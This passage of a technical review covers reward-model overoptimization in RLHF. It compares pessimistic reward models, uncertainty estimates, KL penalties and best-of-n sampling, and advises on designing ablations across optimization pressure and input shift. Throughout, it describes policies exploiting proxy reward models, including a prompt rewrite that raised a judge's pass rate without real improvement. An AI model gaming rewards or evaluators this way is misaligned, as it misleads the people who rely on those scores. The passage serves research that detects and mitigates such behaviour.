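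This dependence on β is partly a choice. Hahami and colleagues point out that the adversary's β and the policy's β play different roles and needn't be equal. They also derive an optimistic counterpart to the formula, β·log E_p[exp(r/β)], by averaging over the uncertainty instead of guarding against it. It raises uncertain scores, and at β = 1 it would value A at 1.79. Either formula can be derived, and the reason to use the cautious one is that optimization is expected to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

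The variance approximation can also be badly wrong. At β = 0.1 it gives A a value of −5.80, although no reward model scored A below −1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores isn't enough to estimate the finer shape of a distribution. With five members and normally distributed scores, even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%. Their paper contains no training runs, so other experiments would have to test whether the predicted pattern appears in practice.

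### Pessimistic tuning with and without a KL penalty

The clearest test so far comes from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. Their method needs only one reward model and builds the caution into it. They start with an ordinary reward model, draw 64 responses to a prompt from the starting policy, and find the one that the reward model scores highest. Then they adjust the reward model to reduce

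(score of that response − score of a reference response) + 10 · (error in predicting people's choices).

The difference in scores pushes down whatever the reward model currently scores highest, while the prediction error holds up the scores that the preference data support. Repeating this should leave high scores only where there is evidence for them.

Xu and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize Reddit posts, using each kind of reward model both with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model judged how often the summaries beat human-written ones. The starting policy's summaries won 25.6% of the time.

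| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |
| Ablation effect of pessimism | −4.2 | +33.6 |

A team that tested pessimism only in its usual setup, with the penalty on, would conclude that it is slightly harmful. Without the penalty, training with pessimism produced the best policy in the table, while training without it produced a policy much worse than the starting point. The pessimistic reward model also allowed the policy to move 114 nats from the reference policy without collapsing, compared with about 9 to 12 nats in the penalized runs.

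These two levels of pressure are very far apart, and with no others tested, the onset could be almost anywhere between them. The results also lack error bars. The 33.6-point gap is too large for that to matter much, but the 4.2-point loss could be chance.

Xu and colleagues did vary the optimization pressure in best-of-n sampling, and found a different pattern. Pessimism raised the win rate by 9.8 points at n = 16, 4.6 at n = 32, 7.2 at n = 64 and 2.6 at n = 128. If pessimism only prevented overoptimization, its benefit should have grown with n. But results with the ordinary reward model were still improving at n = 128, which is only about 3.9 nats from the starting policy, so there was no overoptimization to prevent. The extra tuning may simply have made the reward model better at ranking ordinary responses. Tuning it for equally long without the pessimistic term would test this. Comparing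 results across n is also difficult because they changed n in the tuning step too, so each n had its own reward model.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

An earlier method leaves the reward model as it is and estimates how far to trust each score. A reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, its embedding e, and the last layer multiplies these by a set of weights and adds them up. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, assume that the embeddings are sound and that the errors lie in the last layer's weights, which depend entirely on the preference data. Their uncertainty for a response is

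b·√(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + the sum of e·eᵀ over the responses in the preference data.

The constant b sets the level of caution, and the small term λI ensures that M has an inverse. Suppose every embedding had length 1 and lay along one of two perpendicular directions, with 10,000 responses in the data along the first and 25 along the second. Ignoring λ, the uncertainty would be b/100 for a new response along the first direction and b/5, or 20 times as much, for one along the second. The proof behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network, so the formula is a heuristic for real models.

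One could subtract this uncertainty from each response's score. Zhang and colleagues prefer to find a single set of plausible weights that makes the policy look worst on average relative to a set of reference responses, then train the policy against those weights. This is less cautious, because no single set of weights can be the worst case for every response at once.

In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty. The gold reward rose and then fell under ordinary training but stayed high under their method, so the benefit appeared partway through training. They didn't repeat the comparison at other penalty weights, and their runs on human preferences all used β = 0.05.

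In those runs, their policy's summaries won 75% of comparisons against summaries from ordinary training and lost 18%. This overstates the effect of caution, because their method also uses reference responses. When ordinary training had the same reference responses, their policy won 55% and lost 39%. With only 100 prompts, this 16-point lead has a standard error of nearly 10 points. They also chose the final ordinary-training model by highest proxy reward alone, which favours overoptimized checkpoints, while for their own method they also avoided checkpoints where uncertainty kept growing.

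*From Curiosity to Caution* uses a different signal for best-of-n sampling. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and its error on a new response measures how unusual that response is. On grade-school mathematics, the ordinary reward model reached 78.9% accuracy at its best n but fell to 71.2% at n = 512. With the best of five weights for caution, accuracy was 82.1% at the best n and 81.0% at n = 512. Caution therefore added 3.2 points if each method could be stopped at its best n, and 9.8 points at n = 512.

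Selecting the most typical response without using the reward model still gave 79.8% at n = 512. Most of the gain there came from avoiding strange answers, and the reward model contributed little.

### When the direction of an update is in doubt

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the training update more conservative. They use a version of GRPO with eight responses per prompt, where a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, so an error that flips the advantage's sign makes the policy learn the opposite of what it should.

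For each response, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's last-layer weights that would flip the sign:

Δ = |advantage| / (distance of the response's embedding from the group's average embedding).

The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the level of caution. With ε = 0.2, a response with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 1 has Δ = 0.5 and keeps 60% of its advantage. At a distance of 5, Δ would be 0.1 and the multiplier −1, so training would make the response less likely instead of more likely.

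The table shows how often the policies' responses beat reference responses according to a gold model. P stands for Pythia and Q for Qwen2.5, two families of language models.

| Task and policy | Before training | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, P 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | +39.0 |
| Summaries, Q 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | −0.9 |
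| Summaries, P 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% | +8.4 |
| Summaries, Q 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% | +1.3 |
| Instructions, Q 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | +21.7 |
| Instructions, Q 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% | +8.5 |

The two largest effects occurred in runs where unprotected training achieved little or made the policy worse. The two smallest, both well within the variation between seeds, occurred in runs where it went well. One of these two runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on summaries, also had a stronger KL penalty (β = 0.1) than the other summarization runs and trained for only 500 steps, compared with 2,000 for the Pythia policies. Hahami and colleagues' formula would predict a small effect in that run, though the model also differed.

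For the smallest policy, Ono and colleagues also report the best win rate during training, which was 55.8% without the safeguard and 62.1% with it. Someone who could stop both runs at their peaks would measure a benefit of about 6 points instead of 39.

For this policy, the safeguard helped at KL penalty weights of β = 0.01 and β = 0.005, but at β = 0.001 both runs collapsed, so an ablation at that weight could miss the safeguard's value. The safeguard was not tested on this policy at weights above 0.01, so its effect under a strong penalty is unknown. Its benefit also shrank when the reward model had more preference data.

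It is less clear that uncertainty about unfamiliar responses explains the gain. When Ono and colleagues ignored the embeddings and based the multiplier only on the size of the advantage, the smallest policy still reached 54.3%. So about 85% of the improvement came from discounting or reversing updates for responses that scored close to their group's average.

### What caution costs

A deduction for uncertainty is a loss whenever the uncertain response is good. In the example with A and B, the reward model that gave A −1 may be wrong. If A is really worth 2, choosing B gives up 0.8 points.

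*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) separates this cost from the benefit. It replaces best-of-n sampling with a method that never returns responses below a certain score and, above it, raises a response's probability only in proportion to its score. This is the best policy under a chi-squared penalty of weight β. Up to constant factors, its true reward falls short of a target policy's by at most

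√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

Here ε² is the reward model's squared error, and C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the target policy from the reference policy. The term β·C is the loss caused by caution, which remains even if the reward model is perfect. The term ε²/β is the loss from overoptimization, which shrinks as β, the amount of caution, increases. With the invented values C = 4 and ε = 0.1, both terms equal 0.2 at β = 0.05. Raising β to 0.5 increases the loss from caution to 2.0 and reduces the loss from overoptimization to 0.02.

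For ordinary best-of-n, the corresponding limit on the damage is √(n·ε²), which grows with n, while the cautious method's guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n. The cautious method's advantage should therefore appear with heavy sampling, and a small test may show mostly its drawbacks. Xu and colleagues tried the method with 64 samples per prompt, got a low win rate and left it out of their comparison. They noted that its inventors had used 8,192 samples and that their own test probably underestimated the method.

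Caution lowers peak accuracy more when it relies on a poor measure of uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* also tested a version whose small network learned to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's. Raising the weight on caution from 0 to 0.8 lowered peak accuracy from 78.9% to 78.1% but raised accuracy at n = 512 from 71.2% to 74.9%, so whether this version looks harmful or useful depends on n.

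Zhang and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they set b. A small b may exclude the true reward from the range they guard against, while a large one can leave the policy with little to learn from. They tried four values of b² and chose the one that gave the highest proxy reward on validation prompts while stabilizing uncertainty late in training.

### Can conservatism make hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative training led to more reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to people's choices without a separate reward model. They set DPO's own β to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a higher value holds the policy closer to the reference policy. They then trained each resulting policy further on grade-school mathematics, with the mean score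 of three small reward models as the proxy reward and correct answers as the true reward. Their measure of hacking damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

They propose that a high β narrows the range of the policy's responses and so moves them away from the reward models' training data, and that further training exploits the resulting disagreement between the reward models. Their measurements support only part of this. Disagreement rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the three policies had almost the same entropy before the further training, and the high-β policy's responses were closer to the reward models' training data.

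To explain the narrowing, Sahoo and colleagues state that entropy falls as β rises, but they derive the opposite in their appendix. Their proof also omits a term for the reference policy's probabilities, so it doesn't establish whether entropy rises or falls in general.

The damage measure is fragile. It divides the proxy reward and the true reward by their starting values, subtracts the second result from the first, and adds up the gap over training wherever it is positive. In the low-β run, the gap went as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the divisor would then be about one ten-millionth and a few correct answers would count as an enormous gain. Negative gaps add nothing to the damage, so such a run would score low almost regardless of what the proxy did.

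The experiment also tested only three values of β. Three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation is weak evidence, despite the reported significance below 0.05. The strength of the KL penalty in the later training was proportional to β too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of conservative offline training from that of the penalty.

Even a flawless version of Sahoo and colleagues' experiment would test a different safeguard, because they varied how close the policy stayed to a reference policy. In the later training they used the plain mean of the reward models, with no deduction for uncertainty. To test a conservative reward estimate in their setup, a researcher would start from a single DPO policy, keep the later penalty fixed, and train once on the mean and once on a score lowered for uncertainty. Sahoo and colleagues had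 already computed the disagreement between reward models needed for this test, but used it only to analyse the results.

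## What does a change in the inputs reveal that stronger optimization does not?

Stronger optimization changes a policy's responses but not the prompts it receives. Once people start using the model, the prompts change too, because people write in other languages, ask about other subjects and phrase requests in ways that the training data never contained. A safeguard can be essential when the prompts change but useless under stronger optimization, or the reverse.

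### Two kinds of distribution shift

A reward model scores a prompt and response together, and these pairs can differ from the preference data it was trained on for two reasons. In a policy shift, the policy moves towards high-scoring responses to the same prompts. In a prompt shift, the prompts are new, and even an unchanged policy may answer them with text unlike anything in the preference data.

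If μ is the distribution of prompts, the KL divergence of the new pairs from the old ones has one term for each shift:

KL(new ‖ old) = KL(μ_new ‖ μ_old) + E over x ~ μ_new of KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

A KL penalty limits only policy shift. If the policy is identical to the reference policy, the penalty is zero on every prompt, even one where the reward model's scores are badly wrong. The penalty can therefore prevent a collapse under a policy shift without indicating that the prompts have shifted.

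The timing of new prompts also matters. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model picks a response to every prompt, so its errors on new prompts affect the output immediately. In reinforcement learning, training usually ends before the model is in use, so the reward model never scores responses to later prompts. A safeguard used in training can then affect those responses only through the trained policy.

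### The arithmetic of coverage

A reward model's average error depends on how often the policy produces responses that the model scores incorrectly. Suppose the model overrates one kind of response by 5 points and scores everything else correctly. If the reference policy produces that kind 0.1% of the time, the average error is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 points, which few tests would detect. If a new policy produces it 30% of the time, the average error rises to 1.5 points, even though the reward model hasn't changed. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy could be only about 1.5 nats.

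The same reasoning gives a general bound. For each pair of prompt and response, divide its new probability by its old one, and let C be the largest such ratio. Then

average error on new pairs ≤ C · average error on old pairs,

where all errors count as positive. This holds because the new average is the old average with each error multiplied by its ratio, and no ratio exceeds C. In the example C is 300 and the bound is exact, since all of the error lies where the ratio is largest.

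The bound requires that the reward model and the true reward stay the same, and that every pair that can occur now could also occur before. For a pair that never occurred before, the ratio is infinite and the bound is worthless. A variant replaces C with the chi-squared divergence, which tolerates a few very large ratios:

average error on new pairs ≤ √((1 + χ²) · average squared error on old pairs).

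In the example this also gives 1.5, but it fails in the same way for pairs that never occurred before.

Best-of-n sampling can't make any response more than n times as likely, so C is at most n if the prompts stay the same. If the average error is 0.005, choosing the best of 100 responses can't raise it above 0.5. C has no such limit when the prompts change. If the preference data contained no French prompts, C is infinite for French prompts even at n = 1, and sampling more responses to English prompts won't show how the reward model scores responses to French ones.

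### Keeping the policy within range

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a safeguard against policy shifts. The reward model both scores responses and predicts the next token in the preference data. Tokens to which it gives no probability count as unsupported. During training, PPO estimates the value of each token, which is the reward likely to follow it. The safeguard sets the value of unsupported tokens to the lowest possible and leaves the other values unchanged.

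To test whether unsupported tokens indicate that the proxy reward model is less reliable, they compared responses from training runs with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with a gold model about which response was better 75.9% of the time when the training response was supported and 58.1% when it was unsupported, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on.

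They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies of three sizes. With their safeguard, the gold reward kept rising at every size. They also tried alternatives, including a KL penalty and two conservative ensembles, and most of these led to overoptimization. They varied the weight of the KL penalty too, and their method still worked at divergences where the penalized runs had failed. A response can be far from what the reference policy would write and still resemble the preference data, so a limit on KL divergence rules out some responses that the reward model scores accurately.

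The safeguard's benefit may not hold when the prompts change. Dai and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no response within the reward model's range. If every possible next token were unsupported, all would get the same minimum value, and the safeguard could no longer steer the policy towards a better response.

### Models that tie on familiar data

Tests on familiar data can't show which models will fail on new inputs if many different models pass them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Suppose people prefer polite answers, and in the data every polite answer is long and every rude one is short. A reward model that rewards only politeness,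 one that rewards only length and one that rewards both will predict people's choices equally well on that data, but they will score a short polite answer differently.

Besides underspecification, a model can fail on new data because its training data favour the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so any model that fitted those images well would use them.

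One can tell the two problems apart by training several models that differ only in their random seed and testing them on deliberately changed data. The models should all fail in much the same way if the data favour the wrong feature, but their results should vary if the procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found this variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

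This also suggests which safeguard will matter when the inputs change. An ensemble can help if the procedure is underspecified, because its members may then make different errors, but not if the data favour the wrong feature.

An experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, shows how far two tied models can diverge. They built two kinds of reward model from the same language models and the same preferences. An explicit reward model outputs a score. An implicit one, which is what DPO fits, uses the change in a response's probability:

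r(x, y) = β·log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Explicit and implicit reward models were both trained to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four handwritten responses of each type. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. An implicit reward depends heavily on the exact words, and making one wording more likely can make another wording of the same idea less likely.

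When Razin and colleagues instead changed the subject, training on general conversation and testing on mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better. The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on whether the wording or the subject changed, so "changed inputs" is too vague a description for an ablation.

### How much reward models lose

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered a standard test of reward models in 28 ways that shouldn't affect which of two responses is better. Some changes were mild, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were meant to mislead the model, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program. In the original mathematics problems, every right answer was in a box and every wrong one was under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95%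 to 73%.

They also tested a safeguard that penalizes a reward model during training for the squared difference between its scores for a response and a paraphrase of it. The table shows how often reward models trained with and without this penalty ranked two responses correctly.

| Prompts | Without penalty, original | Without penalty, altered | Effect of penalty, original | Effect of penalty, altered |
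|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | −3.1 | +4.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | −4.2 | +3.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | −5.7 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | −1.7 | +3.2 |

The ordinary reward model lost 9 to 21 points when its inputs were altered. It lost only 5 to 12 from paraphrasing alone, so the harsher changes account for much of the loss. On the original inputs, the penalty lowered accuracy for every type of prompt, so a team that ran its ablation on those inputs would have removed the penalty. On altered inputs, it helped for three of the four types. It may not have helped for the fourth because the training data had no explicit safety examples.

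Ranking accuracy is only an indirect measure of true reward, so Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses. An AI judge preferred the responses chosen by the model trained with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons. They didn't vary the number of responses, so these results don't show whether the advantage grows with optimization pressure.

Drops between benchmarks can be harder to interpret. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built mostly from unpublished prompts from real users, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. But the new test mostly requires picking the best of four responses, rather than the better of two. A reward model that gets each comparison right 90% of the time would get three independent comparisons all right only 73% of the time, so the format alone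 could account for most of the drop.

Their training runs, which used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, are more informative. Most decent reward models led to similar results, whatever their benchmark scores. Results were much worse when a reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used in PPO, and worse still when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap for the reward models with a different base.

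This problem did not show up in best-of-16 sampling, where results had a correlation of 0.87 with benchmark scores across 113 reward models. A team that compared reward models only by best-of-16 sampling could pick one that does badly in PPO. But the two methods differ in more than optimization pressure, so pressure may not explain the different results.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) fitted an adjusted reward on Reddit-style prompts, then used it on a different set of conversations and on malicious prompts. The adjusted reward beat the competing methods on both. This is encouraging, but the result only compares methods on the new prompts, and a method can beat its competitors there even if it is much less accurate than it was on the original prompts.

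### Best-of-n sampling on unfamiliar problems

*From Curiosity to Caution* varied both the number of samples and the inputs. The researchers fitted the small network behind their conservative estimate only on responses to GSM8K training problems. The same 3-billion-parameter model wrote those responses and the ones they later sampled for testing. They tested the network on new GSM8K problems, on MATH-500 (500 harder competition problems) and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics, drawing between 1 and 512 responses per problem.

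The table gives accuracy at each method's best n and at n = 512. The effect is the accuracy with the estimate minus the accuracy of the reward model alone.

| Problems | Reward model alone, best n | Effect of estimate, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | Effect of estimate, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | +3.3 | 71.5% | +9.6 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | +0.8 | 8.5% | +1.6 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | +1.2 | 1.7% | +9.3 |

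Removing the estimate lowers accuracy by more than five points at n = 512 on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, but not on MATH-500. At the best n, removing it lowers accuracy by 3.3 points on GSM8K, and the difference on the two unfamiliar sets is within the reported uncertainty. The headline gain of 15.5% is larger than any of these differences because it is relative, and it appears to compare the protected method at its best n with the reward model alone at n = 512.

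A second ablation can remove the reward model from the same experiment and keep the estimate. The method then picks the most typical-looking response.

| Problems, n = 512 | Both | Estimate alone | Effect of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.1% | 80.3% | +0.8 |
| MATH-500 | 10.1% | 11.9% | −1.8 |
| BigBench-Hard | 11.0% | 22.1% | −11.1 |

Only the new problems showed that the reward model could do serious harm even with the safeguard in place, and that the safeguard was too weak for them. The researchers preferred a caution weight of 0.8, on a scale where 1 ignores the reward model. That weight was the best of those they compared on GSM8K, but a weight of 1 did much better on BigBench-Hard.

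The study's simplified theory shows how more samples can fail to reveal such a problem. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If the error's standard deviation is s times that of the true reward, best-of-n sampling achieves

1 / √(1 + s²)

of the improvement that a perfect reward model would achieve, whatever the value of n. The share is 89% for s = 0.5 and 32% for s = 3. Drawing more responses doesn't change it, but moving to prompts with a larger s does. The theory leaves out the extreme errors that made accuracy fall at large n.

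Part of the estimate's success may come from formatting. GSM8K prompts asked for the final answer in a set format. According to the study, the estimate helps on easier problems by filtering out responses that don't follow that format. In one example, the reward model ranked a correct, properly formatted answer 976th out of 1,000, and adding the estimate moved it to first. That is a real improvement if the format matters, but it is different from recognizing better reasoning.

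### Varying pressure and inputs together

In best-of-n sampling, testing a safeguard on new inputs at n = 1 can't show whether it helps, because there is only one sample to choose from. Testing with a large n but only on familiar inputs can greatly overestimate the n at which the safeguard starts to matter on new ones.

The coverage example shows by how much. Suppose that the overrated responses always get the highest score, that they are 5 points worse than the response that would otherwise win, and that a safeguard rejects all of them. These responses make up 0.1% of responses to familiar prompts and 1% of responses to new ones. The table shows the effect of removing the safeguard.

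| Prompts | n = 1 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 0.5 |
| New | 0 | 3.2 |

With a margin of one point, the safeguard starts to matter at n = 224 on familiar prompts and n = 23 on new ones. A team that only raised n to 100 on familiar prompts, or only tried new prompts at n = 1, would therefore find it unnecessary. Testing several levels of optimization pressure on each of several kinds of input would show the difference, if the levels fall in the right range.

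*From Curiosity to Caution* comes close to running such a grid, with ten values of n on three sets of problems. But its unfamiliar problems are also harder, so the reward model could be failing because of the unfamiliarity or the difficulty. The grid also covers only one policy and mainly one reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty on several tasks, but they fitted new reward models for each task, so the tasks don't test unfamiliar inputs.

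A small addition to the best-of-n study would help separate the effect of problem difficulty on the estimate from the effect of unfamiliarity. The researchers could fit a second network on responses to MATH training problems and compare the two networks' estimates on MATH-500 at every n. The problems would be equally hard for both networks, but only the second would have been fitted on problems of that kind.

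## How should an ablation vary optimization strength?

To find out how much optimization pressure it takes for a safeguard to matter, researchers have to compare two versions, or arms, of the same method, one with the safeguard and one without, at several levels of pressure. They need to decide how to measure pressure, how far to raise it, how to train each arm and how many prompts to test. They should choose the range most carefully, because if the sweep stops before anything goes wrong, no statistical analysis can show where the safeguard starts to matter.

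### Choose what to vary

Researchers can index pressure in several ways, and each makes the two arms equal in a different respect.

| Measure of pressure | What the arms share at each point | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of responses to choose from | Applies only to best-of-n sampling |
| Training steps | Amount of training | A safeguard that slows learning looks harmful early on |
| KL divergence | Distance from the reference policy | Hides the benefit of a safeguard that limits distance |
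| β | Weight of the KL penalty | Needs a new run for each value and can't test the penalty itself |
| Proxy score | Success at raising the score | Breaks down if the safeguard changes the score |

For best-of-n sampling, the obvious way to vary optimization strength is to vary n. Including n = 1 also checks the code, because the effect there must be exactly zero if both arms choose from the same responses.

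Gao and colleagues advise against comparing different optimizers by KL divergence, partly because a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, which adds divergence without any optimization. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a lot while adding only a few nats of divergence. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores and later peaked at a higher gold score.

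A safeguard that uses a conservative estimate subtracts something from every uncertain score, so a proxy score of 2 with the safeguard doesn't represent the same amount of optimization as a proxy score of 2 without it.

Optimization pressure is harder to measure when the optimizer rewrites a prompt that a system reuses, rather than updating the model's parameters or choosing among its responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares all three methods. The number of edits to a prompt is a poor measure of pressure, because one new line can change behaviour much more than a long addition. The paper also gives a counterexample to the idea that the method that can move furthest from its starting point is the most vulnerable, since a small move can be enough to reach a nearby exploit.

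The main axis should be a setting that developers control, such as n in best-of-n sampling or the number of training steps, and each optimizer should have its own sweep. Logging the KL divergence and the proxy score at every point takes little extra work and lets others replot the curve on a different axis.

### Raise the pressure until the unprotected arm fails

The sweep should start around the optimization pressure that developers expect to use. It should then increase the pressure until the arm without the safeguard visibly overoptimizes, meaning that its proxy reward is still rising while its true reward has fallen from its peak by more than the margin. If that never happens, a null result provides little evidence about what the safeguard can prevent.

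Reaching that point can take much more optimization than planned. Coste and colleagues extended their PPO runs from 3,000 to 6,000 steps for their largest reward models because policies improved more slowly against them. In tests of coding agents, *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between proxy and real performance widened as the agents' step budget grew. A safeguard that made agents review their own work reduced reward hacking on one of two benchmarks, but only with some review timings.

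If the budget runs out before the unprotected arm fails, researchers can deliberately make the proxy worse, for example by fitting it to fewer comparisons or flipping some of the labels. A safeguard that helps under those conditions is at least capable of working. This test doesn't show how much optimization it takes for the real proxy to start failing, so researchers can report only that the threshold, if there is one, lies above the tested range.

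True reward can rise and then fall, but Wahi cites work on selection methods in which it could also rise throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. It can also stay flat. In one production system that Wahi describes, a rewritten prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge rewarded, while the system's precision at finding defects didn't change. Researchers should therefore record both proxy and true reward at every point instead of only the gap between them, which also depends on the units of the two scores.

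### Space the settings by ratios

Nobody knows the onset in advance, even to within a factor of ten, so the settings should grow by a constant factor. With n = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384, each step from n = 4 onwards adds between 1.2 and 1.4 nats. Eight equally spaced values from 1 to 12,500 would waste most of the effort, because all but the first would be at n ≈ 1,790 or above, between 6.5 and 8.4 nats.

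Once researchers find two neighbouring settings with the onset between them, they can test a few more settings in that range. The same spacing works for training steps and for β, except that β decreases as optimization gets stronger.

### Give both arms a fair chance

A safeguard can look useful only because its inventors tuned the arm with it better than the arm without it. The clearest evidence comes from a different field, research on the optimizers that turn gradients into parameter updates during language model pretraining. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) checked claims that new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned baseline, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion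 parameters the alternatives were about 1.1 times as fast.

Using the same settings for both arms doesn't solve this. The Lion optimizer worked best with a weight decay (a pull on the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, whereas AdamW needed about 0.1. Each arm of an ablation should get its own search over settings such as the learning rate, with the same number of attempts.

β is also a measure of pressure, so tuning it separately for each method can make the pressure unequal. Coste and colleagues picked the best penalty weight for each method in their main PPO comparison. With noisy labels, this gave the ensemble's mean a weight of 0.1 and every other method 0.01. Such a comparison can show whether one method beats another when each has its best penalty. To measure the effect at a given pressure, researchers also have to compare the methods at the same β.

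Searching for the best setting also biases its score upward. If five settings are equally good and chance gives each result a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the five will score about 1.7 points above their average. Choosing the setting on one set of runs and prompts and measuring the effect on new ones avoids this bias.

### Don't stop at the peak

Early stopping undermines this kind of test, though it is good practice in development. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest true reward removes the part of the curve where the safeguard was supposed to matter. With Ono and colleagues' smallest policy, this would have cut the measured effect from 39 points to about 6. Both figures are worth reporting, because the smaller one applies to teams that can measure true reward during training and the larger one to teams that can't.

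A second trap is to take all the points on the curve from a single training run. Coste and colleagues did this when they plotted reward against KL divergence over the course of a run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that longer training could find a policy with the same divergence as one partway through the run but a higher reward. They instead trained a separate policy for each penalty weight, roughly to convergence, and plotted only the end points.

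Suppose a prompt starts with four equally likely responses, and only the first two earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 has diverged from the starting policy by 0.19 nats and earns 0.8 on average. One with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 has diverged slightly more, by 0.22 nats, but earns only 0.6. If the first is a finished policy and the second a checkpoint, comparing them at equal divergence would make an advantage from longer training look like an effect of the first arm's safeguard.

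A team that will train once, for a fixed number of steps, needs the curve from a single run, while a team that will tune β needs the end points. They can't mix the two. If the learning rate falls during training, a checkpoint halfway through a 3,000-step run also isn't equivalent to the result of a 1,500-step run. Wen and colleagues saw the ranking of optimizers change, sometimes more than once, while the learning rate was falling.

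### Repeat the training, not just the test

Checkpoints from one training run share that run's random variation, so eight checkpoints are not eight independent repetitions, and testing on more prompts doesn't fix this. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared two training runs of one configuration that differed only in their random seed. Their losses differed by 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.021, so anyone relying on the usual test over items would have concluded that two identical methods differed.

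Suppose that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points and that each arm has three runs. The standard error of the effect is then at least

2·√(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 1.6 points,

even with infinitely many prompts. Because six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, such a test would reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more. That is enough to find a collapse but not to find a modest benefit.

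An ablation needs more runs to detect a collapse that happens only with some seeds. If an unprotected policy collapses in one run out of five, a set of three runs will show no collapse about half the time, and 14 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Repeated responses to the same prompts provide less information than the same number of independent responses. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each, for 468 pairs of results per model. Because results on the same task tended to be similar, these pairs provided only as much information as 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the outcome.

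### Measure true reward with something independent

Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the proxy may miss reward hacking, so the evaluator should not be trained on that data. They also suspect that models with the same pretraining share errors, so splitting the data between the proxy and the evaluator helps only partly.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons can't replace the sweep. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and concluded that accuracy alone may not capture overoptimization.

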